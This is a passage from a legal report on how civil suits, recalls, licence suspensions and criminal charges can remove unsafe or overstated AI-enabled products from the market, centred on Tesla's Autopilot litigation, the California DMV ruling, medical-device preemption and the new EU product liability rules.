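# Civil Liability and Criminal Prosecution as Ways to Remove Unsafe AI-Enabled Products from the Market

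## The legal tools and what counts as removing a product

An AI-enabled product is one whose safety or usefulness depends on software that perceives, predicts, decides or generates. Examples include cars that steer themselves on the motorway, chatbots, and programs that read medical scans. When such a product hurts people, or cannot do what its maker says, two branches of law apply. Civil law lets the people harmed, and some public bodies, sue the maker for money or for an order to change its conduct. Criminal law lets the state punish the maker, or the people who run it, for an offence. Regulators can also press for a recall, which is a correction or withdrawal of units already sold, and some can suspend a licence the maker needs.

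Very little of this law mentions AI. Legislatures and courts made most of it for railways, drugs and ordinary cars, and lawyers now apply it to software. Dickinson (2026) defends this approach in *Law Proofing the Future* because general rules on harm, contract and crime already cover the new cases, while statutes written in haste for one technology tend to entrench the biggest firms and quickly become outdated. Even if that is right, it doesn't tell us how often these general rules remove a bad product from the market and how often they only make its maker pay.

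### Dangerous products and overstated ones

A dangerous product exposes users or bystanders to harm that a better design or a clearer warning would have reduced. A product is overstated if a company sells it, or raises money for it, on claims about its abilities that it does not meet, whether or not it has injured anyone. Buyers or investors lose money as a result.

U.S. and California regulators found fault with both the design and the advertising of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and brakes while a human must keep supervising. Investigators at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, concluded that Tesla's means of keeping drivers attentive were too weak for a system that gave them so much latitude. They identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played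 a role. *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced a December 2025 ruling by the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. Tesla's website had also described trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which the cars could not manage.

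The safety finding and the advertising finding did not depend on each other. If Tesla had sold the same software as "lane assist", with the same lax monitoring, the advertising case would have failed but the safety finding could have stood. The advertising case alone might have survived if Tesla had kept the name but made the car slow to a stop whenever the driver looked away. In practice, the two problems made each other worse. NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and a name that promises too much widens that gap. Injury lawyers also connect the two. In a suit over a fatal 2023 crash, which Tesla settled on confidential terms, they pleaded a product defect and misleading claims together, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

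### Four degrees of removal

Removal can mean four outcomes, which protect people to very different extents. In the mildest, the maker drops a claim or a name, and the product stays on sale and works as before, but buyers get a more accurate description of it. For example, Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing in February 2026 and so avoided a 30-day licence suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

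Disabling or changing a feature goes further, because the product itself behaves differently. Tesla's December 2023 recall, for example, covered every model with any version of Autopilot (NHTSA, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). In its filing, Tesla accepted that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". It changed those controls, but the cars stayed on the road with Autopilot. NHTSA later opened a query into the recall.

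A halt to sales protects future buyers but not people who already own the product. Withdrawing units already sold is the most complete outcome, but it is unusual for cars. NHTSA's *Vehicle Recalls* lists repair, replacement and refund as the ordinary remedies and mentions repurchase only "in rare cases".

A maker may also do more than the law requires. California's order concerned the name "Autopilot", but Tesla ended the feature itself in the United States in January 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). How easily a product can be removed also depends on its form. An operator that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it or switch it off for everyone in a day, but nobody can reliably recall a model whose files the public has downloaded.

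### Six tools

In nearly all civil cases, the claimant must show that the facts alleged are more likely true than not. American lawyers call this standard the preponderance of the evidence, and British lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. A prosecutor must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. The same internal emails can therefore be enough to establish civil liability but not enough for a conviction.

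An injured person, or the family of someone who has died, can bring an injury suit. Most of these suits rest on product liability, the civil law that makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. The defect may be in the design, the making of a particular unit, or the warnings. In principle liability is strict, meaning that the court does not consider how careful the manufacturer was. In design cases, though, courts often come close to considering this because they compare the product with alternatives that existed at the time, as Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. A service provider is usually liable only for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Software has traits of both products and services, so whether a court treats a chatbot as a product or a service can determine what the plaintiff has to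 prove.

An injured person can win money in these cases, but courts do not ordinarily order the company to stop selling the product. A jury may add punitive damages on top of compensation to punish and deter, though many states require "clear and convincing" proof for them. In August 2025, a Miami jury awarded $243 million against Tesla, including $200 million in punitive damages. The award was still under appeal when 快科技 published *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* in July 2026.

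In a class action, one person or a few sue on behalf of everyone with the same legal claim. A judge must first certify the class, which means finding that its members' claims have enough in common. Class actions fit cases about overstated products because each buyer's loss may be too small to justify suing alone, and the seller made the same statement to all of them. Defendants can dispute that last point. Tesla has asked a federal appeals court to decertify classes of "Full Self-Driving" buyers, arguing that there is no proof they all saw the statement at issue, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. Plaintiffs must show that their claims are more likely than not true. The court can award damages or refunds and forbid a practice.

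A public body can bring a consumer-protection suit without waiting for an injured customer. In the United States, the usual plaintiffs are the Federal Trade Commission and the state attorneys general. They must prove, again on the civil standard, that a claim was likely to mislead, but they generally need not prove intent to deceive. Courts can order the company to stop making the claim, impose civil penalties and in many cases require refunds. Because the suit concerns what the company said, its most direct result is an end to the claim, which is the mildest degree of removal.

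Recalls usually start with the maker. An archived NHTSA page divides vehicle recalls into those that manufacturers begin on their own, those influenced by the agency's investigations, and those it orders through the courts. By the time of that page, recalls had covered more than 390 million vehicles. A recall is required when a vehicle or its equipment creates an unreasonable safety risk or fails a minimum safety standard. Nobody has to prove fault, and the government has to prove the defect to a judge, on the civil standard, only if the maker refuses to act. The owner pays nothing for the remedy, which is sometimes a software update, according to Consumer Reports. The regulator can fine a carmaker that hides a defect or is slow to fix it. The Food and Drug Administration oversees recalls of medical devices.

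An agency that issued a licence or permit can move to suspend it, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) did with Tesla. The DMV filed accusations in November 2023. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge proposed in November suspending both Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV adopted the findings but put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold, and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the Autopilot name before the dealer suspension would begin. The agency usually has to show that its claims are more likely than not to be true, though some states require stronger proof before taking away a professional licence. A suspension can stop sales or operations outright, but only within the territory and activity that the licence covers. European and British authorities have a wider version of this power over cars, because they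 approve each vehicle type before sale and can withdraw the approval. American carmakers certify their own compliance, so there is no such approval to withdraw.

Only a prosecutor can bring a criminal charge. Most offences require a wrongful act and a guilty mind, and Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* describes how hard it is to prove a guilty mind against the maker of a dangerous technology. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, and the jury acquitted the company. Cases about generative AI may be harder still, since a developer can say that nobody foresaw what the model would produce. Cases about overstated products look easier, because a founder who tells investors that the software works usually knows whether it does. Wire fraud, the US crime of using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property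 by deception, fits these cases well. A few regulatory offences, notably over food, drugs and medical devices, require no guilty mind, and prosecutors can use them against a manager who had the power to prevent the violation.

### How a company can commit a crime

A federal court can convict a company of a crime, although no court can jail one. In 1909 the Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction and saw no good reason why the law should not attribute the knowledge and purposes of agents to their corporation. *Corporate Criminal Liability*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, lists three conditions for the rule that grew from this decision. An officer, employee or agent must have committed the offence, within the scope of the job, and at least partly to benefit the company.

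These conditions are easy to meet. The company need not have profited, and it can be guilty even if it told the employee not to do it. The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, its guidance for federal prosecutors, gives the example of Automated Medical Laboratories, which blamed the crime on the personal ambition of a subsidiary's employee. The appeals court upheld the company's conviction, reasoning that the employee's advancement depended on the company doing well.

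Under this rule, courts have not settled whether they may combine what several employees knew. This matters when a test engineer has seen the software fail and someone in marketing who doesn't know this promises that it works. Many American states use a narrower rule based on the conduct of senior managers. English law long required the guilt of a company's "directing mind", but a 2023 statute extended the test to senior managers for economic crimes. Convicting the company does not clear the people involved, and the US Department of Justice tells its prosecutors to pursue culpable individuals even when the company offers to plead guilty.

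Many corporate cases never reach a verdict. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges and later drop them if the company pays and complies with conditions. Under a non-prosecution agreement, they file none. The company typically accepts a statement of facts, pays a penalty or restitution, reforms its compliance programme and sometimes hires and pays for an outside monitor. Prosecutors usually drop the charges after two or three years, according to *Soft on Corporate Crime*, a critique by the campaign group Public Citizen, which argues that the agreements shield companies from the consequences that would deter them.

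Prosecutors adopted these agreements to avoid harming people who had done nothing wrong. The usual example of such harm is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed, with the loss of thousands of jobs, after it was indicted and convicted over destroyed Enron records. GAO's *Corporate Crime* (2009), a study by Congress's audit office, found that the number of agreements rose from four in fiscal year 2003 to 38 in 2007, and that the Justice Department had no measure of whether they worked. Twelve judges who had handled such cases told GAO that they were generally not involved in the process. In Britain, by contrast, an agreement takes effect only if a judge finds it fair and in the interests of justice. Since March 2026, a single American policy has covered nearly all corporate criminal matters. According to the National Law Review's summary, a company that reports its own misconduct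 under this policy may receive no charge, a non-prosecution agreement, or whatever outcome the prosecutor thinks fit.

### Punishment in one place, recall in another

Most criminal sentences punish past conduct without ordering a recall, so a company can plead guilty over a product, pay the fine and keep selling it. The bodies that can order a recall cannot imprison anyone. Even if a regulator gets every unit repaired, the people who hid the defect may face no punishment beyond the penalty imposed on their employer.

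The gap is partly a matter of habit, because judges have a power that would close some of it. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Remedial Orders*, a court that puts a company on probation may require it to reduce the risk of future harm from the offence, and the commentary gives a product recall after a food and drug violation as an example. The commission's *Chapter 8*, on sentencing organisations, applies its probation provisions to every felony and to the most serious class of misdemeanour. But judges do not have to order recalls, and the Justice Department's account of corporate punishment lists fines, restitution and compliance measures without mentioning the product. Sentencing also often comes years after the sales, when a regulator may already have acted.

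A conviction can also remove a product from the market indirectly. An agency may bar the company from government contracts or federally funded health programmes, which can mean losing much of the market for a medical device. The sentencing guidelines call for fines that take all the assets of a company that exists for criminal purposes, which would probably end sales of its product. Short of that, removal depends on prosecutors and regulators working together. The Justice Department tells prosecutors to weigh civil and regulatory alternatives and to stay in early and regular contact with the officials who handle them.

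| Tool | Who starts it | Standard of proof | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury suit | Injured person or family | More likely than not; often higher for punitive damages | Money, sometimes including punitive damages |
| Class action | One or a few people, for a class that a judge certifies | More likely than not | Damages or refunds; an end to a practice |
| Consumer-protection suit by a public body | Federal Trade Commission or state attorney general | More likely than not | An end to the claim; civil penalties; often refunds |
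| Recall | Usually the maker, often under a regulator's pressure; sometimes the regulator | None if the maker agrees; more likely than not if a vehicle maker fights it in court | Free repair (including by software update), replacement or refund; rarely repurchase |
| Licence or permit suspension | The agency that issued it | Usually more likely than not | A halt to sales or operations within the licence's reach |
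| Criminal charge | Federal or state prosecutor | Beyond reasonable doubt | Prison for individuals; fines, restitution and probation for companies; a recall only as a condition of probation, at the judge's discretion |

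## Injury suits against makers of automated products

An injury suit can force a company to hand over internal records, but the suit usually takes years. *Benavides v. Tesla*, which led to the $243 million Miami award, has gone through almost every stage.

### The Key Largo crash

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, a two-lane road with few lights. The system limited the car to 45 miles per hour there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. The display showed a warning that cruise control would no longer brake. About a minute later, as he approached a T-junction, he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died. Her boyfriend,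 Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). It sounded no alarm about them and never applied its emergency brakes. McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and he later accepted that nothing had prevented him from stopping.

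### From complaint to trial

A suit begins with a complaint, in which the claimant sets out the facts and legal claims. Benavides Leon's estate filed its complaint on 22 April 2021, three days before Florida's two-year limit for wrongful-death suits expired. Tesla moved the case to federal court, where it was later combined with Angulo's separate suit. The two claimants accused Tesla of defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. Judge Beth Bloom rejected the manufacturing and misrepresentation claims before trial, according to a case summary by Midpage (2025), a legal research service.

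Next, in discovery, each side can make the other produce documents and answer questions under oath. In this case, the car's records showed that Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention in the three months he had owned the car. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On his last trip, he had been locked out once and was one chime away from a second lockout. Tesla's surveys also showed that a significant number of consumers thought the name "Autopilot" meant the car could drive itself.

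The two sides also disputed the crash data. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the plaintiffs, said on a Bloomberg podcast that the data had been deleted and that a forensic specialist had recovered it. Tesla denies any cover-up and says that Bloom found before trial that it had not acted in bad faith. But in October 2025, after the verdict, she sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

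In extreme cases, a judge can decide the whole suit against a party that withholds evidence. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reported that a family suing Tesla over the death of a 19-year-old asked a Florida state court to do this, alleging that the company had repeatedly refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests.

The parties can settle at any point, usually confidentially. A settlement spares the family a trial, but much of the evidence may stay private, and no court rules on whether the product was defective. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the *Benavides* trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*.

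If the parties don't settle, the judge decides which experts' methods are reliable enough for them to testify before a jury. This step matters a great deal in software cases because Florida plaintiffs must prove a design defect through experts. Cummings and another expert, Alan Moore, testified for the plaintiffs. Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, tested 2019 cars from Mercedes-Benz, Subaru and Volvo to show that no car of that year would have avoided the crash. Bloom excluded his daylight tests, in which the cars approached a target from behind at 25 miles per hour. She admitted his night tests, in which they approached the side of a vehicle at about 60 miles per hour. The plaintiffs objected that Harrington had left the cars' driver-assistance systems off, but Bloom let the jury decide how much that mattered.

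Before trial, a defendant can also ask for summary judgment, which ends a claim if no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff. In June 2025 Bloom denied summary judgment on the design and warning claims, and the case went to a jury in Miami.

### When a design is defective

Florida courts use two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Many other American states rely mainly on the risk-utility test.

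Neither test requires a maker to build an accident-proof product. Under a Florida statute, the jury must also consider what was technically possible when the maker built the product, so it judges a 2019 car by what was known in 2019.

Few people know from experience what driver-assistance software can do, so consumers' expectations come largely from the maker's advertising, warnings and choice of name. An exaggerated claim can therefore help to prove a design defect.

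The plaintiffs identified three faults in Autopilot. Drivers could activate it on roads for which, according to Tesla's manual, it was not intended. It monitored drivers' attention by checking for their hands on the steering wheel, and a driver it had locked out could restart it by parking briefly. It also detected the obstacles at the junction but did not brake or sound an alarm.

The plaintiffs pointed to alternatives such as Cadillac's Super Cruise, which by 2019 worked only on roads that suited it. They also cited a 2017 recommendation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator, that carmakers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Moore proposed simpler changes, such as disabling automatic steering for a week after three forced disengagements.

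Tesla replied that no car in 2019 had all the features the plaintiffs wanted, and that industry guidance left the driver to decide when to use driver assistance. This reply is strongest on braking, because Tesla had designed its emergency brakes for a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and Moore conceded he had never concluded that they should have triggered. It is weaker on limiting the roads where drivers could use the system, because a competitor already sold one that did this, and on a longer lockout, which would have needed no new sensors.

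### Warnings and advertising

To prove failure to warn, a plaintiff must show that a warning was inadequate and that this caused the injury. The maker need not warn of a danger that is obvious or that the user already knows. The claim usually fails if the user never read the warning, unless the maker's fault kept the user from reading it.

Several facts favored Tesla. Its manual said automatic steering was only for fully attentive drivers on highways and limited-access roads, and each time drivers switched it on, a message told them to keep their hands on the wheel. McGee knew it was his job to stop at signs. Tesla also argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking.

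Bloom thought the jury had to consider whether it was obvious that a driver could not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, rather than the question Tesla was asking. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes.

The plaintiffs could not win on misrepresentation alone. McGee didn't think that remarks by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had influenced his purchase, and nothing showed that he had seen a Tesla commercial claiming that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". But a court judges whether a danger is obvious from the viewpoint of a reasonable person, so for the warning claim it didn't matter which advertisements McGee had seen. Bloom could therefore consider Musk's safety claims and the name "Autopilot" in deciding that this claim should go to a jury.

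### Software as a product

Hardly anyone disputes that a car's software is part of the product. The maker sells it inside a physical object, and Bloom analysed Autopilot's road limits and driver monitoring as she would any other part of the design.

American courts have had more difficulty with software sold or used on its own, because the traditional definition of a product covers physical goods. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher strictly liable to readers who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on its mushroom guide. But the judges suggested that software might be different if it failed to do what its designer intended. Courts have since tended to separate how an app works, which can be a defective design, from the ideas it conveys, which generally cannot. Plaintiffs in the first chatbot suits have had to rely on this distinction.

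### Dividing the blame

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash and McGee 67 percent. It put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, $20 million more than their lawyers had requested. Of that total, $70 million was for Angulo. In Florida each defendant generally pays only for its own share of the fault, so Tesla owed $42.57 million in compensation. Insurance Journal reported that McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

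WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, described the verdict as the first in the United States to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot. Two California juries had sided with the company in 2023, but the people hurt in those crashes were inside the Teslas. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had done nothing wrong, so the jury had only McGee's fault to weigh against Tesla's.

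A driver who sues has a harder case because courts reduce any award by the driver's own share of the blame. Under a 2023 Florida statute, claimants who are more than half responsible for their own injuries receive nothing. If McGee were hurt in a similar crash today and a jury divided the fault the same way, he could recover nothing from Tesla.

### The appeal and the cap on punitive damages

After the verdict, Tesla (2025) asked Judge Bloom to set it aside, order a new trial or reduce the award. Tesla blamed McGee alone and argued that the plaintiffs' lawyers had inflamed the jury with evidence about missing data, Musk's statements and unrelated crashes. Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

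Florida limits punitive damages in most cases to three times the compensatory damages "awarded to each claimant". The parties disagree about which compensation figure to multiply. Three times the full loss of $129 million is $387 million, so a cap on that basis would not reduce the $200 million in punitive damages. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other industry groups, Bloom used the full $129 million as her baseline.

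Tesla and its supporters would triple only the $42.57 million in compensation that the company owes. That would reduce the punitive damages to $127.71 million and the whole judgment to about $170 million. The Chamber gives the example of a defendant who is 1 percent to blame for a $1 million loss. If the cap were based on the full loss, that defendant could owe $3 million in punitive damages on top of $10,000 in compensation.

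Some authority supports using the smaller figure. In *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds* (2023), the Florida Supreme Court compared a $16 million punitive award with the $150,000 that remained after the division of fault, not the original $300,000. But as Tesla acknowledges, the court did not expressly decide how the statutory cap works.

Tesla also relies on the US Constitution. The Supreme Court has suggested that where compensation is already substantial, punitive damages may have to be about equal to it. On that argument, the plaintiffs could keep at most $42.57 million in punitive damages.

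| Possible result on appeal | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands in full | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| One-to-one constitutional limit | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| No punitive damages | $42.57m | None | $42.57m |

Before interest and legal costs, Tesla would pay less than the $60 million settlement it declined only in the last of these cases, or if it won on liability or a new trial.

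Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a supporting brief in July 2026, which the attorneys general of Georgia and Alabama joined. They asked the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. If the court upheld liability, they asked it to strike the punitive damages or limit them to three times Tesla's own share. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) similarly argued against any punitive damages, stressing that the jury had put most of the blame on McGee.

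Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Its Supreme Court has described the standard in product cases as "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter". Tesla's best precedent on this point is *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner* (2025), which concerned another fatal Autopilot crash in 2019. Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal refused to let the driver's family seek punitive damages because Autopilot had met industry standards and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. Federal courts normally follow state appeals courts on questions of state law.

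*Banner* may now be a weaker precedent. It concerned the family's request, before any trial, to add a claim for punitive damages. In June 2026 the Florida Supreme Court held in *Perlmutter v. Federal Insurance* that judges may not weigh the evidence at that stage and that the clear-and-convincing standard applies only at trial, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's summary of the case. Tesla can still argue that the evidence at the *Benavides* trial fell short of that standard. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the Eleventh Circuit appeal as pending in August 2026.

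### The makers' objection

Tesla and the business groups say that the verdict makes a careful manufacturer pay for harm caused by a reckless driver. The Chamber calls this an "innovation tax". It points out that the plaintiffs argued only that a car with Autopilot needed road restrictions or camera monitoring, not that every car did. Tesla might therefore have reduced its legal risk by selling a car with no driver assistance, even though such features may save lives. Juries also judge older designs with knowledge of later ones. Some proposed fixes have their own dangers. For example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake unnecessarily and be hit from behind.

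The plaintiffs reply that manufacturers must guard against foreseeable carelessness, and that driver assistance encourages it because people who seldom need to intervene stop paying attention. Tesla had a record of McGee's 23 lockouts and kept letting him use the system. The plaintiffs said they wanted a car that was "far less deadly", not a perfect one.

Their reply is persuasive on the lockouts and the road limits, since Tesla knew about the problem and the changes were feasible. The objection is stronger against the braking theory. A manufacturer cannot learn from the jury's general finding of fault which design would have been acceptable, and this uncertainty is a drawback. But the Chamber does not name any carmaker in its brief that has withdrawn a safety feature because of a verdict, so its prediction about innovation remains untested.

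Florida's legislature may settle part of the argument. A bill to limit the liability of driver-assistance makers and narrow the grounds for punitive damages died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

### The effect on the product

Bloom's judgment does not require Tesla to change Autopilot, and the main changes to the product have other explanations. The December 2023 recall came well before the trial, and California held the hearing in its licensing case over the name before the Miami jury reached its verdict. Cummings, who is not a neutral witness, credits lawsuits with pushing Tesla to add the word "supervised" to "Full Self-Driving".

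The settlement value of claims seems to have changed more clearly. Electrek reported that Tesla settled at least four other Autopilot crash suits after the *Benavides* verdict, and Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported a further settlement in September 2026. The plaintiffs in those cases may have received better offers because of the verdict, but the public learned little about how the system had failed.

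The judgment is small for Tesla. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the jury that the company was worth about $77 billion, or $33.7 million for each day since the crash. The judgment equals roughly a week at that rate. Tesla recorded an "immaterial accrual" for the case, according to Fintool, a financial data site. Dozens of similar cases could add up to much more, particularly if the punitive damages survive the appeal.

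### When federal approval blocks a suit

Carmakers can seldom defeat an injury suit by pointing to federal regulation. Congress provided that meeting a federal vehicle safety standard does not in itself exempt a manufacturer from liability, and NHTSA has set no performance standard for systems like Autopilot. Makers of some medical devices have a much stronger defence called preemption, in which federal law blocks a state-law claim. A 1976 statute forbids states to impose device safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. Whether a jury's verdict counts as such a requirement depends on how the device reached the market.

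Most medical devices that need federal review go through clearance, also called the 510(k) route. The maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient sued after her pacemaker, which Medtronic had sold through this route, failed and she needed emergency surgery. The Supreme Court let her suit proceed because the FDA had checked the device's similarity to older ones and had not required any particular design.

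High-risk devices generally need premarket approval, in which the FDA reviews evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. According to the Court in *Lohr*, an approval took the agency about 1,200 hours on average, compared with 20 for a clearance. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter with premarket approval that burst in a patient's artery. The Court ruled eight to one for Medtronic. Once the FDA has approved a design, the maker cannot change it in ways that affect safety without the agency's permission, and a jury that found the design defective would in effect be demanding a different one.

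The justices disagreed about who should judge such devices. Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that a jury sees the patient a device has hurt but not those it has helped, while the FDA weighs both. Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in dissent that Congress had passed the statute to protect patients after a series of device injuries, and that it would have been strange for Congress to take away their right to sue without saying so.

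Under *Riegel*, a patient can still sue in the narrow case where the maker broke an FDA requirement and the same conduct breached a matching duty under state law. Such a claim is hard to draft without the company's records, which a plaintiff usually gets only after the complaint survives a motion to dismiss.

Most AI-enabled devices have come to market through clearance, so their makers usually cannot rely on *Riegel*. A patient may therefore have a claim over software that the FDA compared with an older program, but not over riskier software that it examined in full. The Supreme Court has not decided how preemption applies to devices authorized through De Novo, the FDA's route for new types of device with low to moderate risk.

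### The new European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and settles the argument over whether software is a product. The new directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product whether a company sells it inside a device, as a download or as an online service. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

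A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning after release affects its safety, and whether a regulator has ordered a recall. A manufacturer that still controls the software can be liable for a harmful update, or for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe.

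The directive gives European claimants some of the help that Americans get from discovery. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, if the claimant has shown that it is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

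Britain is no longer bound by EU law and keeps its own 1987 statute, which Parliament based on the older directive. The statute defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is unclear whether software without a physical carrier counts.

The directive would also have changed the result for the Key Largo victims. Under it, a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes an injured person because a third party, such as a careless driver, contributed to the harm. Tesla would have owed the victims full compensation and would have had to seek McGee's share from him. However, the directive does not provide for punitive damages, and European courts award far less for injury and bereavement than the Miami jury did.

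## Class actions and consumer-protection cases over exaggerated claims

Most people who have paid for Tesla's self-driving software have never crashed. Their complaint is that they paid for a car that would drive itself and got one they have to supervise. Buyers can sue over that without being hurt, but their claims differ from those in *Benavides*. Public bodies can bring similar cases more easily.

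### Paying for more than the product does

Under the economic-loss rule, American courts generally do not allow product-liability claims from buyers whose only complaint is that a product falls short of their expectations. These buyers have to rely on the contract and its warranties, or on laws against fraud and misleading advertising.

The buyer's loss is usually the difference between what they paid and what the product was worth. A driver who paid $3,000 for software that would have sold for $1,000 under an accurate description has lost $2,000, even if the software never made a mistake. If the software was worth nothing, the loss is the whole price.

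Investors who lose money on an overstated product sue under securities law, where a case can fail because of the exact wording of the company's claim. Two pension funds accused Tesla and Elon Musk of overstating how safe its self-driving technology was. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against them in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal*, 2025). The judges interpreted Musk's statements to mean that drivers were safer with the technology than without it, not that the technology drove better than people.

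### What a class must show

Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over a $2,000 claim, so buyers usually need a class action. In federal court, Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the conditions. The group must be so large that having everyone join the suit individually would be impractical, and in the Ninth Circuit 40 people are usually enough. Its members must share a question of law or fact, and the person leading the case must have a claim typical of the group's and adequately represent the others.

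A class seeking money must also show that a class action is better than the alternatives and that the shared questions outweigh the individual ones. Many classes fail on the second requirement, called predominance. In February 2026 the Ninth Circuit partly reversed the certification of classes of Ford truck owners who complained of violent shaking in the steering. The trial judge had not adequately examined whether the owners could prove the defect with common evidence, according to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Partially Reverses Certification of Classes Challenging Ford Trucks* (2026).

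In advertising cases, predominance depends on who saw the claim and who relied on it. California law makes reliance fairly easy to prove. If a false claim would have mattered to a reasonable buyer, the court can infer that the class members relied on it. But the plaintiffs must first show that the claim reached the whole class.

### The hardware claim

In early 2017 Thomas LoSavio paid Tesla $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot, a package of driver-assistance features, and $3,000 for Full Self-Driving (FSD) on a new Model S. He says he had read on Tesla's website that its cars had the hardware needed to drive themselves, and he expected the software within a year or two. He and several other buyers sued in September 2022, and the court combined their cases.

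Musk had made the hardware claim at a press conference on 19 October 2016, when he said every car leaving the factory had the cameras and computing power for "Level 5" autonomy, which means driving anywhere without a human driver. Tesla put a version of the claim on its website and left it there until August 2024, while it fitted newer cars with better computers and cameras. Musk later told investors that Tesla would have to replace the computers of FSD buyers who had the older Hardware 3, and that this would be "painful and difficult".

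Tesla argued that each hardware version would need its own proof. The plaintiffs' engineering expert, Vince Socci, answered that the sensors in every version shared the same weakness: they could not handle bad weather. Tesla offered no expert to rebut him. Tesla's website also told buyers that self-driving depended on "extensive software validation and regulatory approval", but the plaintiffs presented evidence that the company had never applied to California for the approval it would need.

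Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the warranty claims against Tesla in May 2024 but let the claims of fraud, negligence and misleading advertising continue. On 18 August 2025 she certified three classes in *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (2025). The plaintiffs sought full refunds for Full Self-Driving (FSD), arguing that it had no value because Tesla had delivered no feature it could plausibly market as safe, reliable self-driving. This theory is ambitious because FSD buyers did receive features such as automatic steering on city streets. To certify the classes, Lin had to find only that the theory could be accepted or rejected for all class members together, not that it was correct.

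### Did every buyer see it?

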